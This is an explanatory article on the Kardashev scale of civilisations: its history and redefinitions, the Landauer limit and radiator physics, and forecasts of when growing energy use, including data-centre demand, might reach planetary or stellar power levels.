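# The Kardashev scale of civilisations, and what using a whole star's energy would mean for computing

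## Power, waste heat and the numbered types of civilisation

The Kardashev scale classifies civilisations by how much power they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev introduced it in 1964 while estimating how much power an extraterrestrial civilisation could put into a radio transmitter. Astronomers who look for signs of technology elsewhere still use it as shorthand. Its three types correspond to the power of a planet, a star and a galaxy. Humanity has not reached the first type by the usual modern definition, and nobody has found a civilisation of the second or third.

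The scale is now also used to think about the limits of computing. Computers turn electricity into heat, and certain steps of a calculation must release a minimum amount of it, so a given power supply limits how many of those steps can happen each second. People who speculate about computers the size of a solar system therefore start with a star's output in watts, as people who search for aliens do.

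### Energy, power and primary energy

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy is supplied or used, and its unit, the watt, is one joule per second. A 10-watt lamp that burns for an hour uses 36,000 joules. The kilowatt-hour on electricity bills is a unit of energy, equal to 3.6 million joules, although the "watt" in its name can make it sound like a unit of power.

*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. A terawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10^15 joules (10^15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros), so the year's total was about 1.75 × 10^18 joules. Dividing that by the 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives an average power of 5.5 × 10^10 watts, or 55 gigawatts.

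Those 55 gigawatts are electricity, whereas primary energy is energy as people take it from nature, before the losses in power stations and transmission lines. A coal plant turns about three units of fuel into one of electricity, and a gas plant about two into one (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026, *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*). A solar panel or a wind turbine burns no fuel, so statisticians count either the electricity it produces or the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same amount, which gives a figure about 2.5 times as large. The Energy Institute, whose yearly review is a main source for world totals, has moved from the second method to the first.

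Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, assumes that the world's 2025 mix of power stations used 2.3 units of primary energy for each unit of electricity delivered. At that ratio, the data centres' 55 gigawatts of electricity required about 130 gigawatts of primary energy.

### The three types and the formula

On the continuous scale now in common use, a Type I civilisation uses 10^16 watts, roughly the scale of a planet; a Type II uses 10^26 watts, the scale of a star; and a Type III uses 10^36 watts, the scale of a galaxy. The term "Type I" is ambiguous unless the power is given, because its definition has varied. Kardashev set it at 4 × 10^12 watts, the power humanity was using in 1964, while many later writers define it as using all the sunlight that reaches a planet.

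The even spacing comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In a passage from 1973 that *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016) quotes, Sagan put the gap between neighbouring types at "a factor of about ten billion" and suggested decimal grades between them, with 10^16 watts as Type 1.0 and 10^17 as Type 1.1. The formula that follows from this gives the Kardashev index, K:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

Here P is the civilisation's power in watts, and log10 P is the power to which ten must be raised to give P, so for 10^16 watts it is 16. Subtracting 6 sets the zero of the scale at a million watts. Dividing by 10 makes each unit of K a ten-billion-fold increase in power. A rise of 0.1 in K means ten times the power, and doubling the power adds about 0.03. Solving for P gives P = 10^(10K + 6).

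The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so log10 P is 26.58. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives a K of about 2.06. The same steps give the rest of this table.

| Power | Watts | log10 P | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025, as primary energy | 1.3 × 10^11 | 11.11 | 0.51 |
| Humanity in 2025, as primary energy | 1.9 × 10^13 | 13.28 | 0.73 |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 17.23 | 1.12 |
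| One per cent of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^24 | 24.58 | 1.86 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 26.58 | 2.06 |
| A hundred billion Suns | 3.8 × 10^37 | 37.58 | 3.16 |

A small difference in K can represent a large amount of hardware. A civilisation that captured one per cent of the Sun's light would already have a K of 1.86, but it would still need to capture the other 99 per cent to use the Sun's whole output.

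The second decimal place also depends on how K is defined. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the detectable signs of technology, sets K at exactly 2 for the Sun's output, which lowers every value in the table by about 0.06. Variant definitions put present-day humanity between 0.55 and 0.76, according to the same review. Even a 2.5-fold difference in how primary energy is counted would move K by only 0.04.

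People usually associate Type II with the Dyson swarm, many separate collectors that orbit a star and together catch much of its light. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's description, a "loose collection or swarm of objects", and uses the better-known name "Dyson sphere" for any such arrangement, whatever its shape.

K depends only on power, a limitation that *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) points out. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) notes that a civilisation that wastes its energy gets the same rating as one that puts the same power into sophisticated computation. If a civilisation halved its energy use by insulating its houses and improving its engines, its rating would drop by 0.03, even though nobody would be worse off. The scale does not measure knowledge, welfare or wisdom, but it does give a crude idea of how easily a distant astronomer might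 detect a civilisation. According to *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, this is probably why the scale has lasted.

### Why used energy leaves as heat

Energy usually ends up as heat after somebody uses it. A car engine burns fuel to set the car moving, and then air resistance, tyres and brakes turn the motion into heat. A lamp's light warms the walls that absorb it. Wright (2023) observes in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that nearly all the work technology does on Earth ends this way. So does the energy that plants take from sunlight and animals take from plants. This heat is usually called waste heat, even where the energy did something useful first. Better machines do more with each joule, but the joule still ends up as heat.

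A civilisation could send some of its energy away in another form, such as a radio beam pointed into deep space, and that energy would not warm anything at home. It could also store energy, but not for long at the scale of a star's output. Wright notes that the power is so large that a structure storing it would quickly hold enough energy to break its own chemical bonds and fly apart despite its own gravity. In the long run, a civilisation that uses the Sun's whole output at home must therefore give off 3.8 × 10^26 watts of heat.

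On Earth, air and water carry waste heat away from a machine. In space the machine has neither, and it has to radiate the heat, mostly as infrared light. An ideal black surface radiates

P = σAT^4

where A is its area in square metres, T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero, so that 300 K is 27 °C), and σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Because of the fourth power, a surface at twice the temperature radiates sixteen times as much. At 300 K each square metre sheds 459 watts, and at 600 K about 7,350.

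By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, an ideal radiator at temperature T needs an area of A = P/(σT^4) to emit power P. To radiate one megawatt from one face, it needs 136 square metres at 600 K, about 2,180 at 300 K, and about 34,800 at 150 K, or nearly five football pitches. Real radiators must be larger because their surfaces emit somewhat less than ideal ones and sunlight falling on them adds to the heat load.

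All this favours a hot radiator. The reason to want a cold one comes from the physics of computing.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer cannot erase information without releasing heat. A bit, the smallest unit of information, is either 0 or 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before.

Condon and colleagues illustrate erasure with a single particle in a cylinder. If the particle is in the top half, the bit is 1, and if it is in the bottom half, the bit is 0. Now a piston pushes down from the top until only the bottom half is left. The bit is 0, and nothing in the cylinder shows what it was earlier. The push took work, because the particle kept striking the piston, and that work passed into the surroundings as heat. For a very slow push, the heat comes to

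E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which NIST, the American standards institute, lists as 1.380649 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The natural logarithm of 2, written ln 2, is about 0.693. The 2 comes from halving the particle's space. A faster push releases more heat.

At 300 K, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as Landauer's limit, is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so a computer using one watt could erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits a second. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (Frank, 2019) derives the limit from statistical physics that is more than a century old and reviews laboratory experiments that confirm it.

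The limit applies to irreversible operations, which discard information. Ordinary computers perform these constantly. An AND gate, a basic part of a processor, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the inputs cannot be recovered from the output alone.

Present hardware uses far more energy than the Landauer limit. Gurses uses a figure of 6.5 × 10^-16 joules for each switch of a high-performance logic gate in 2023, about 230,000 times the limit at 300 K. Other published figures range from roughly 11,000 to a million times the limit, depending on the transistor and how much of the wiring is included.

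Since the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, a computer at 30 K could in principle erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. However, it would need a radiator a thousand times larger to erase bits at the same rate, because it would produce a tenth of the heat but each square metre of radiator would shed only a ten-thousandth as much.

Refrigerating the processor while keeping a warm radiator does not avoid the problem, because the minimum energy needed depends on the temperature at which the heat finally leaves. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that runs at an estimated five times the limit, but at −269 °C (about 4 K), where the energy for the refrigerator takes away much of its advantage over ordinary chips. The limit is 75 times lower at 4 K than at 300 K, but even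 a perfect refrigerator moving heat from 4 K to a radiator at 300 K has to deliver 75 joules to the radiator for each joule it removes.

Reversible computing can in principle use less energy than the Landauer limit, because each step keeps enough information to run backwards and so erases nothing. Errors still occur, however. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that correcting errors and preparing blank memory are both irreversible, so each bit erased for either purpose still dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy.

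The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to make any calculation reversible. The machine saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then retraces its steps to clear the workspace without erasing it. In its original form the method can need as much extra memory as the calculation has steps, though later versions use less memory but take longer. Reducing the remaining heat, which comes from friction-like losses, also requires running the logic more slowly, as Gurses notes.

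Some experimental evidence supports the principle. In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) sent tiny magnetic vortices, representing bits, round a ring of 256 superconducting junctions. They measured less heat per shift than Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 at frequencies up to about 1.4 billion circuits of the ring per second. But a shift only moves a bit from one place to the next, and a second ring, which included components proposed for reversible logic, gave off about sixteen times the limit per shift. Condon and colleagues consider reversible machines not yet ready for widespread use, and almost every computer now running is highly irreversible. Anyone estimating how much computing a star could power therefore has to specify whether the machines are reversible.

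## Kardashev's 1964 transmitters and how the types were redefined

Kardashev introduced his types in *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, a short 1964 paper on how much information one civilisation could send to another by radio across interstellar space, and how much power that would take. Types I, II and III were three sizes of power supply for the transmitter. Kardashev worked at the Sternberg Astronomical Institute in Moscow, and in May 1964 he took part in a Soviet conference on extraterrestrial civilisations at the Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory in Armenia.

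A sender who does not know where the listeners are has to broadcast in every direction at once. This wastes almost all the power, but it lets any civilisation within range pick up the signal as soon as it has built a receiver. Kardashev's result depends heavily on broadcasting this way.

### From watts to bits per second

Suppose a transmitter radiates a power P equally in all directions. By the time the signal has travelled a distance R, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πR². An antenna with a collecting area A therefore picks up

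S = PA / (4πR²)

The antenna also picks up noise from the sky, and the receiver's electronics add more. Engineers express this noise as a temperature T, because a warm body gives off radio noise in proportion to its temperature. Over a band of frequencies B hertz wide, the noise power is

N = kTB

where k is Boltzmann's constant again. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that a channel with this signal and this noise can carry at most

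C = B log2(1 + S/N)

bits per second without errors.

Kardashev gave a fuller version in a chapter of Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), a collection of Soviet papers that first appeared in Russian in 1969. He added the noise caused by radiation arriving in separate photons. This noise increases with frequency, while at low frequencies the Galaxy's own radio emission drowns out weak signals. The spectrum is quietest between these extremes, and Kardashev recommended wavelengths of roughly 10 to 50 centimetres for a signal meant only to attract attention.

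L. M. Gindilis, who wrote another chapter of the same book, used an antenna area of 10,000 square metres and a noise temperature of 10 K. The table below uses the same two figures and assumes a bandwidth of one gigahertz and a sender that puts its civilisation's entire power into the transmitter. It ignores the expansion of the universe.

| Sender | 1,000 light years | 100,000 light years | 1 billion light years |
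|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, 4 × 10^12 W | 0.37 bits/s | 3.7 × 10^-5 bits/s | 3.7 × 10^-13 bits/s |
| Type II, 4 × 10^26 W | 1.5 × 10^10 bits/s | 1.8 × 10^9 bits/s | 37 bits/s |
| Type III, 4 × 10^37 W | 5.1 × 10^10 bits/s | 3.8 × 10^10 bits/s | 1.1 × 10^10 bits/s |

Kardashev considered transmitting all of humanity's publications, which he estimated at about 10^8 works of about a million bits each, or 10^14 bits in all. He noted that a channel of 10^9 bits per second across the Galaxy could carry them all in about a day. Over the Galaxy's width of roughly 100,000 light years, the Type II sender in the table would need 15 hours. The Type I sender would deliver one bit every seven and a half hours and take 85 billion years to finish, about six times the present age of the universe.

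Widening the band would not help the Type I sender. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, log2(1 + S/N) is very nearly S/(N ln 2). Since N is kTB, the bandwidth cancels and the rate becomes

C = S / (kT ln 2)

The antenna must therefore capture at least kT ln 2 of energy for each bit, the same expression as the Landauer limit for erasing a bit. At 10 K that is 9.6 × 10^-23 joules, but the antenna receives only 3.6 × 10^-27 joules a second from the Type I transmitter across the Galaxy. To receive 10^9 bits per second in the one-gigahertz band, the listeners would need an antenna with a collecting area more than 700 times the surface area of the Earth.

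A Type III sender has so much power that bandwidth limits its data rate more than distance does. Its advantage over a Type II sender appears at distances between galaxies. At a billion light years, a Type II sender could transmit only 37 bits per second, while a Type III sender could still send Kardashev's 10^14 bits in a few hours.

A Type I civilisation could not send a library to everyone, but it could send a short message. In his later chapter, Kardashev suggested that 10 to 100 bits would be enough to mark a signal as artificial. He gave a 60-bit example that lists the first eight prime numbers (he counted 1 as a prime) followed by their sum. By the table's figures, a Type I sender would need under three minutes of transmission to send those 60 bits to a listener 1,000 light years away, if the listener's antenna happened to point the right way.

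Aiming the transmitter changes the result even more. Gindilis calculated that two civilisations 1,000 light years apart, each with a large antenna pointed at the other, could exchange one bit per second with a one-megawatt transmitter. A hundred-word telegram would take about 42 minutes and 700 kilowatt-hours, which he priced at 28 roubles. He wrote that a broadcast needs enormous power because the sender doesn't know where the recipient is.

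A signal also needs far less power to be detected than to be decoded. The American researcher Robert Gray estimated in 2020 that 10^15 watts would make a broadcast in all directions detectable at 1,000 light years by a 100-metre dish, and that 10^18 watts would do the same at 50,000 light years. Both figures fall in the wide gap between Kardashev's Types I and II.

The calculation also suggested looking for signals that at first sight resemble natural radio sources, because a transmission that carries a lot of information needs a wide band of frequencies. Kardashev proposed that two catalogued sources, CTA-21 and CTA-102, might be artificial. The American radio astronomer Frank Drake called this "extremely unlikely" in Time's *Space Mystery from Way Out*. According to Universe Today, astronomers later learned that CTA-102 is a quasar, the bright and naturally variable core of a distant galaxy.

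### The three values and the growth forecast

Kardashev gave the power for each type in ergs per second, a unit equal to a ten-millionth of a watt. In watts, the three figures are 4 × 10^12, 4 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^37.

Kardashev defined Type I as a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth", and its figure is an estimate of humanity's energy consumption at the time. World consumption in 1965 was 4.9 × 10^12 watts according to later statistics, close to his estimate. The Type II figure is the Sun's output, rounded up slightly. The Type III figure, 4 × 10^37 watts, is what the Galaxy would emit if it had a hundred billion stars, as Kardashev stated, and each were as bright as the Sun. Most stars are dimmer, and Gray cites two lower estimates of the Milky Way's real output, 8.8 × 10^36 and 2.6 × 10^37 watts.

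Valentin Ivanov, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory, told Space.com for *The Kardashev scale* that Kardashev picked "things that are easy to visualize". That is plausible, but the Type II value is also part of his argument, since by the figures above, sending a civilisation's whole written record across a galaxy in a day would take about one star's output.

Kardashev expected readers to find such powers absurd, and he answered with compound growth. If consumption starts at P0 and rises by 1% a year, then after t years it is

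P = P0 × 1.01^t

and solving for the time gives

t = ln(P/P0) / ln 1.01

Type II uses 10^14 times as much power as Type I. At 1% annual growth, getting from Type I to Type II takes ln(10^14) / ln(1.01) = 32.24 / 0.00995, or 3,240 years, which Kardashev rounded to 3,200. Type III uses 10^25 times as much power as Type I, so getting there from Type I takes 57.56 / 0.00995, or about 5,800 years. At 2% growth, both times would be roughly half as long.

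A civilisation that runs on starlight could not reach Type III in 5,800 years, because nothing travels faster than light. In that time it could spread at most 5,800 light years from home, and a circle of that radius covers only a little over 1% of the area of a disc 100,000 light years across. Its growth would have to slow long before it reached most of the Galaxy's stars.

The Type II date has no such obstacle, and its accuracy hardly matters for Kardashev's purpose. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* cites an estimate that the median Earth-like planet is about 6.4 billion years old, nearly two billion years older than the Earth. Even if consumption grew by only a thousandth of a per cent a year, going from Type I to Type II would take 3.2 million years. An astronomer deciding what to search for needs only the weaker claim that some civilisations have had enough time. The arithmetic does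 not support the separate assumption that any of them would keep growing.

### How Type I moved

Kardashev's Type I described humanity in 1964, so it soon went out of date. By 1969 Gindilis, in his chapter of Kaplan's collection, had kept Kardashev's terminology but extended Type I to cover every planetary civilisation from the Earth's level up to 10^17 watts, about the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth. He chose that ceiling because he thought a planet that released much more heat would upset its own climate. Humanity was near the bottom of this range.

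Carl Sagan introduced the decimal grades in 1973, making Type I a point on a continuous scale. He set neighbouring types a factor of 10^10 apart. That is close to the factor of 10^11 between Kardashev's Types II and III, but Kardashev's Types I and II differ by a factor of 10^14. Sagan's even spacing works only because he placed Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts, 2,500 times higher than Kardashev had. He gave no reason for the choice. Gray thought Sagan probably wanted the tidy series 10^16, 10^26, 10^36, and may have had sunlight roughly in mind.

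Sagan also wrote that these were watts used "for interstellar communication", but nobody applies the scale that way. His own rating for humanity, 0.7, uses the world's total energy consumption. If only transmitter power counted, the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, once among the most powerful transmitters on Earth, would alone rate Type 0.0, because Gray's figures imply that it ran at about a million watts.

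Writers usually credit the formula for K to Sagan's 1973 book, but the book contains no equation. The earliest version Gray could find was in a Wikipedia article dated 27 November 2004.

The third reading defines Type I by all the sunlight falling on a planet. The earliest example Gray found in the literature was a 1994 paper by Guillermo Lemarchand, although Gindilis had used the same quantity as a ceiling 25 years earlier. Lemarchand described Type I both as close to contemporary civilisation and as having an energy capability equal to the sunlight reaching the Earth. These descriptions cannot both be true, because that sunlight carries more than ten thousand times the power humanity was using at the time.

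Similar mixtures have kept appearing, and Nielsen's *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) collects several. The historian George Basalla wrote in 2006 that the Earth falls short of Type I because its inhabitants cannot capture all the sunlight they receive, and in the same passage gave Kardashev's figure for the energy they were already using. In 2008 the physicist Michio Kaku defined a Type I civilisation as using all the sunlight striking a planet and added that it might control the weather and earthquakes, though Kardashev had written nothing of the kind. Earthguide's *Kardashev cultures*, a university glossary entry, credits Kardashev with a Type I civilisation that can use "the power available on a planet".

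A civilisation's rank depends heavily on which reading is used. The percentages and multiples in this table show each civilisation's power relative to the Type I value at the head of the column.

| Civilisation | K | Kardashev: 4 × 10^12 W | Sagan: 10^16 W | All sunlight: 1.7 × 10^17 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 1964, 4 × 10^12 W | 0.66 | Type I | Below Type I (0.04%) | Below Type I (0.002%) |
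| Humanity in 2025, 1.9 × 10^13 W | 0.73 | Past Type I (4.8 times) | Below Type I (0.19%) | Below Type I (0.011%) |
| An imagined civilisation, 2 × 10^16 W | 1.03 | Past Type I (5,000 times) | Past Type I (2 times) | Below Type I (12%) |

Humanity has therefore already passed Kardashev's own Type I, although popular accounts usually describe Type I as a distant goal. Kardashev defined it as "close to" the 1964 level without explaining how close. Humanity has passed that level by a factor of five, which is tiny compared with the factor of 10^14 between his Type I and Type II.

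In 2020, Gray replaced the Roman numerals with ordinary numbers, kept Sagan's spacing, and added a type at each end. Type 0 is 10^6 watts, which he called the biological scale because a blue whale swimming hard uses nearly half that. Type 4 is 10^46 watts, within a factor of about a hundred of the light output of the observable universe. Sagan had ruled out a Type IV because it "by definition talks only to itself", which makes sense if the scale is about sending messages. Gray's scale covers power used for any purpose, so he didn't need this restriction.

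Gray also created matching scales for stored information, population and the mass of everything a civilisation has built. In 2015 humanity scored 0.72 for power, 0.99 for population and 0.75 for construction. The information score was 1.2 or 1.5, depending on how fast he assumed the world's stored data had grown since 1998. He proposed no theory of how the four quantities are related, and a high score on one does not imply a high score on another.

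### Capability, consumption and the use of a crude scale

The definitions conflate capability with consumption, a flaw that better numbers would not fix. Kardashev described Type II as a civilisation "capable of harnessing" the energy of its own star, then attached a figure for energy consumption. A civilisation that knows how to surround its star with collectors but chooses not to has the capability, yet it might consume no more energy than ours.

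Nielsen objects to a related confusion between using a particular source of energy and using an equivalent amount. Stars differ greatly in brightness. A civilisation that captured all the light of a dim red star with a thousandth of the Sun's output would fit Kardashev's description, because it had harnessed its own star, but it would use only 3.8 × 10^23 watts and have a K of 1.76. Another civilisation might reach Kardashev's number by producing 4 × 10^26 watts in fusion reactors, yet not fit his description because it left its star alone. Nielsen would fix an amount of energy that does not depend on any civilisation's home star.

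In *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that the energy values should not be read literally, because most stars are fainter than the Sun and a milestone matters mainly for what it shows about a civilisation's command of its own surroundings. This is reasonable for describing how far a civilisation has developed, but it fits less well with his main defence of the scale, which concerns what astronomers can detect. Detection depends on the power reaching the telescope, and a complete swarm around the dim red star would be a thousand times fainter than one around the Sun, so Nielsen's fixed number of watts is more useful for planning a search.

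Ćirković defends the scale on practical grounds. He points out that a science often needs to sort its objects before it can explain them, and compares the scale to Linnaeus's classification of species, which came a century before Darwin. Matter in the universe is gathered into planets, stars and galaxies, so three types based on them correspond to objects astronomers can observe. On this view the scale is a rule of thumb for searches and was never meant as a theory of how civilisations develop.

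Other writers have proposed richer classifications. In 2007, for example, Zoltán Galántai suggested ranking civilisations by the size of the disaster they could survive. Such resilience may well matter more to a civilisation than its energy use, but Ćirković replies that nobody could observe it from another star. He adds that the most resilient civilisations would be those that had spread most widely, so the ranking would again depend on resource use, which Galántai wanted to avoid.

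Ćirković also describes cases where the scale would fail. In one, from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, people have moved their minds into tiny, extremely efficient computers. They understand physics well enough to rebuild a solar system but have no wish to, and they give off too little heat for anyone to notice. In another, from the film *Forbidden Planet*, a vanished species has left an immensely powerful machine buried underground. Ćirković considers such cases rare and of little practical importance, partly because so few people have thought of any. That is weak evidence, and a search for large energy use could not show that quiet civilisations are rare, because it would miss them however common they were.

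Ćirković's advice about targets is more persuasive. He argues that a single Type III civilisation would be easier to find than a thousand civilisations like ours, or perhaps even a million. But the Milky Way plainly does not contain one, since its stars look and behave as natural stars should. Civilisations at humanity's level could be common nearby without present instruments detecting them. The best target is therefore the most conspicuous kind of civilisation that observations have not yet ruled out. Ćirković conjectures that this is a civilisation a little above Type II, which uses the energy of one star or a few.

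## Humanity's energy use and the heat limit at Type I

Humanity used 600.3 exajoules of primary energy in 2025, according to Gurses (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts this 1.7% above the year before. The total averages 1.9 × 10^13 watts, which gives humanity a K of 0.73. For a world population of 8.2 billion, that is about 2,300 watts per person, roughly the power of an electric kettle running continuously. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the energy. In a foreword to the review, the think tank Ember estimates that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. The other third also becomes heat after use.

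Data centres account for little of this total. They use 55 gigawatts, which is 1.5% of the world's electricity according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), and about 0.7% of its primary energy by Gurses's conversion. Switching off every data centre would lower humanity's K by 0.0003. But according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, their electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, ten times as fast as the world's energy supply, and electricity use in data centres built for AI grew by 50%.

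Published totals for world energy use differ by several per cent. Our World in Data's *Energy mix* (2026) explains that the Energy Institute counts commercially traded fuels, which leaves out the firewood many households gather themselves. The institute also counts a nuclear plant by the heat of its reactor, so according to Our World in Data, 100 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity add about 300 to the total, while the same amount of solar electricity adds only 100. The total can therefore fall when solar panels replace coal plants, even if people use the same amount of electricity.

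The choice of method can also cause confusion. *Kardashev's Conundrum*, which fits curves to the world's energy record, uses 2.02 × 10^13 watts for 2024, or 636 exajoules over the year. This is more than the Energy Institute reports for the following year. The paper describes its data as free of any fuel-equivalent conversion, but its figures probably include one. The data came from Our World in Data, which applied such a conversion until August 2026, according to a note on its page *What's the difference between direct and substituted primary energy?* (2021). The difference changes humanity's K by less than 0.003.

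### Forecasts based on percentage growth

As in Kardashev's forecast, the time that demand D takes to reach a target L follows from its growth rate r, here compounded continuously:

t = ln(L/D) / r

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses this formula with the Sun's output as L, but it works for any target. The paper estimates that world energy use grew by an average of 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024. For Type I, L is 10^16 watts, about 526 times present demand. The natural logarithm of 526 is 6.27, and dividing that by 0.0214 gives 293 years, so at that rate humanity would reach Type I around 2320.

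Growth has recently been slower than that. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts it at 1.3% in 2025, just below the average for the previous decade. At 1.3% a year, humanity would reach Type I in 480 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith focus more on a much faster rate. The power demand of data centres has grown by about 15% a year over the last five years, and they consider what would happen if all energy demand grew that fast. They start from 633 exajoules a year, or 2.0 × 10^13 watts. The Sun's output is 1.9 × 10^13 times larger, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 30.6. Dividing by 0.15 gives 204 years for demand to reach the Sun's output.

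The table adds their other limits, which they derive in the same way, and a row for Type I. The middle column uses the historical growth rate.

| Limit | Years at 2.14% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Type I, 10^16 W | 290 | 42 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 420 | 60 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100 °C | 470 | 67 |
| Fusion plants use up the deuterium in the oceans | 940 | 150 |
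| The Sun's whole output | 1,430 | 204 |
| New stars lie too far away to reach in time, even at the speed of light | 1,930 | 240 |

Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could fuel fusion reactors. The deuterium in the oceans holds more than twenty million times as much energy as all the coal, oil, gas and uranium in the paper's inventory, but it would run out in a century and a half if energy use grew by 15% a year.

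World energy demand has never grown at anything close to 15% a year for long, so a more cautious estimate might start from data centres alone. The Sun's output is 7.0 × 10^15 times the 5.5 × 10^10 watts they use. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 36.5, and dividing it by 0.15 gives 243 years. Data centres use about 1/345 as much power as humanity as a whole, but starting from them delays the date by only 39 years, because power use growing at 15% a year increases 345-fold in that time. The date therefore depends little on the paper's decision to apply the data-centre growth rate to the whole world, and mainly on the assumption that anything can keep growing by 15% a year for two centuries.

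At that rate, demand doubles every 4.6 years. By the paper's figures, data centres' demand has doubled fewer than two times since 2015, and it would have to double about 53 times to reach the Sun's output. Half of all the collectors around the Sun would have to be built during the last doubling, in less than five years.

Growth close to 15% a year is plausible for the next few years. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies growth of 13% or 14% a year, and it sees room for more growth after that. It also describes shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections, and says technology companies can no longer pay for the construction from their own balance sheets. The energy used for each AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but newer uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy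 per query as simple text. Nobody knows how these trends will balance, even in 2040.

Nachtrieb and Smith list factors that could slow growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written text for training. Smith works at Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which stands to gain if industry moves into space, and he and Nachtrieb call collecting solar power there "the obvious next step" if the growth continues. Anyone can check their arithmetic, so the affiliation is mainly a reason to examine their choice of growth rate closely.

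An older forecast went wrong in a similar way. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, humanity's heat output would rival the energy coming from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Humanity was then using about 6 × 10^12 watts, so his date implies growth of about 5% a year. Energy use was growing about that fast in the 1960s, but growth slowed in the 1970s and has averaged much less since.

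### A straight line through the same data

*Kardashev's Conundrum* tests whether the world's energy use has grown by a constant percentage each year. In the paper, the astronomer S. Gurovich fits an exponential curve and a straight line to annual energy use from 1965 to 2024. The best-fitting exponential grows by 2.01% a year, while the line rises by 2.44 × 10^11 watts a year. Each accounts for 98.7% of the variation in the data, and a statistical comparison that also considers predictive accuracy does not clearly favour either. The 1% annual growth that Kardashev assumed in 1964 fits far worse.

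The two curves give very different futures. If energy use keeps rising by 2.44 × 10^11 watts a year, humanity will reach 10^16 watts in about 41,000 years and the Sun's output in 1.6 × 10^15 years, more than 100,000 times the present age of the universe. The exponential reaches the Sun's output around the year 3547. (One passage in the paper gives this as roughly 3,500 years, apparently mistaking the calendar date for a length of time.)

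The record is too short to show whether energy use will follow the straight line or the exponential. Use rose about fourfold between 1965 and 2024, and over that range a gentle exponential looks much like a straight line, especially when recessions and oil shocks push the data off both. The two curves would separate clearly only later this century. Starting from the paper's figure for 2024, the straight line reaches 3.9 × 10^13 watts in 2100 and the exponential 9.3 × 10^13. Type I requires a 500-fold rise from the 2024 level, and Type II a rise by a factor of 2 × 10^13.

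Growth in energy use over the last decade fits the linear projection better than the exponential one. A constant yearly increase is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, and 2.44 × 10^11 watts is now about 1.2% or 1.3% of world energy use. That is close to the IEA's growth figure of 1.3% for 2025 and to its average for the previous decade. The Energy Institute's 1.7% lies between the linear and exponential rates. But we cannot tell from ten years of slower growth what the next thousand will be like, and a large new use of energy could make growth faster. Data centres are not yet large enough to do this, since they use 0.7% of primary energy and, at 17% growth, add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in world demand.

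Gurovich goes further and concludes that Type II is out of reach on any realistic path. The straight line takes far too long, and he rules out sustained exponential growth mainly because its waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable. The second argument fails for a civilisation that puts its collectors and machines in space, where the heat need not warm its planet. Gurovich accepts that expansion into space could restore exponential growth, which leaves little of the claimed impossibility. He also objects that an exponential cannot fall, whereas energy use did fall in 2009 and 2020. A rising straight line cannot fall either. (His own remedy for the conundrum is to measure energy per unit of computing instead of energy alone.)

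Other forecasts show how much the result depends on the choice of curve. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2060*, trained a machine-learning model on economic, population and climate data from 66 countries and predicted world energy use of 928 to 940 exajoules in 2060, for a K of 0.7474. The predicted rise was nearly linear, and they say Type I might be millennia away if nothing changes. Even with a fusion boom as large as the last industrial revolution, K would reach only 0.77 by 2100.

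Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study that projected humanity would reach Type I in the middle of the 24th century. That study fitted a straight line to K instead of to energy use. K rises with the logarithm of power, so a straight line in K means power grows exponentially, and reaching Type I around 2350 corresponds to growth of about 1.9% a year.

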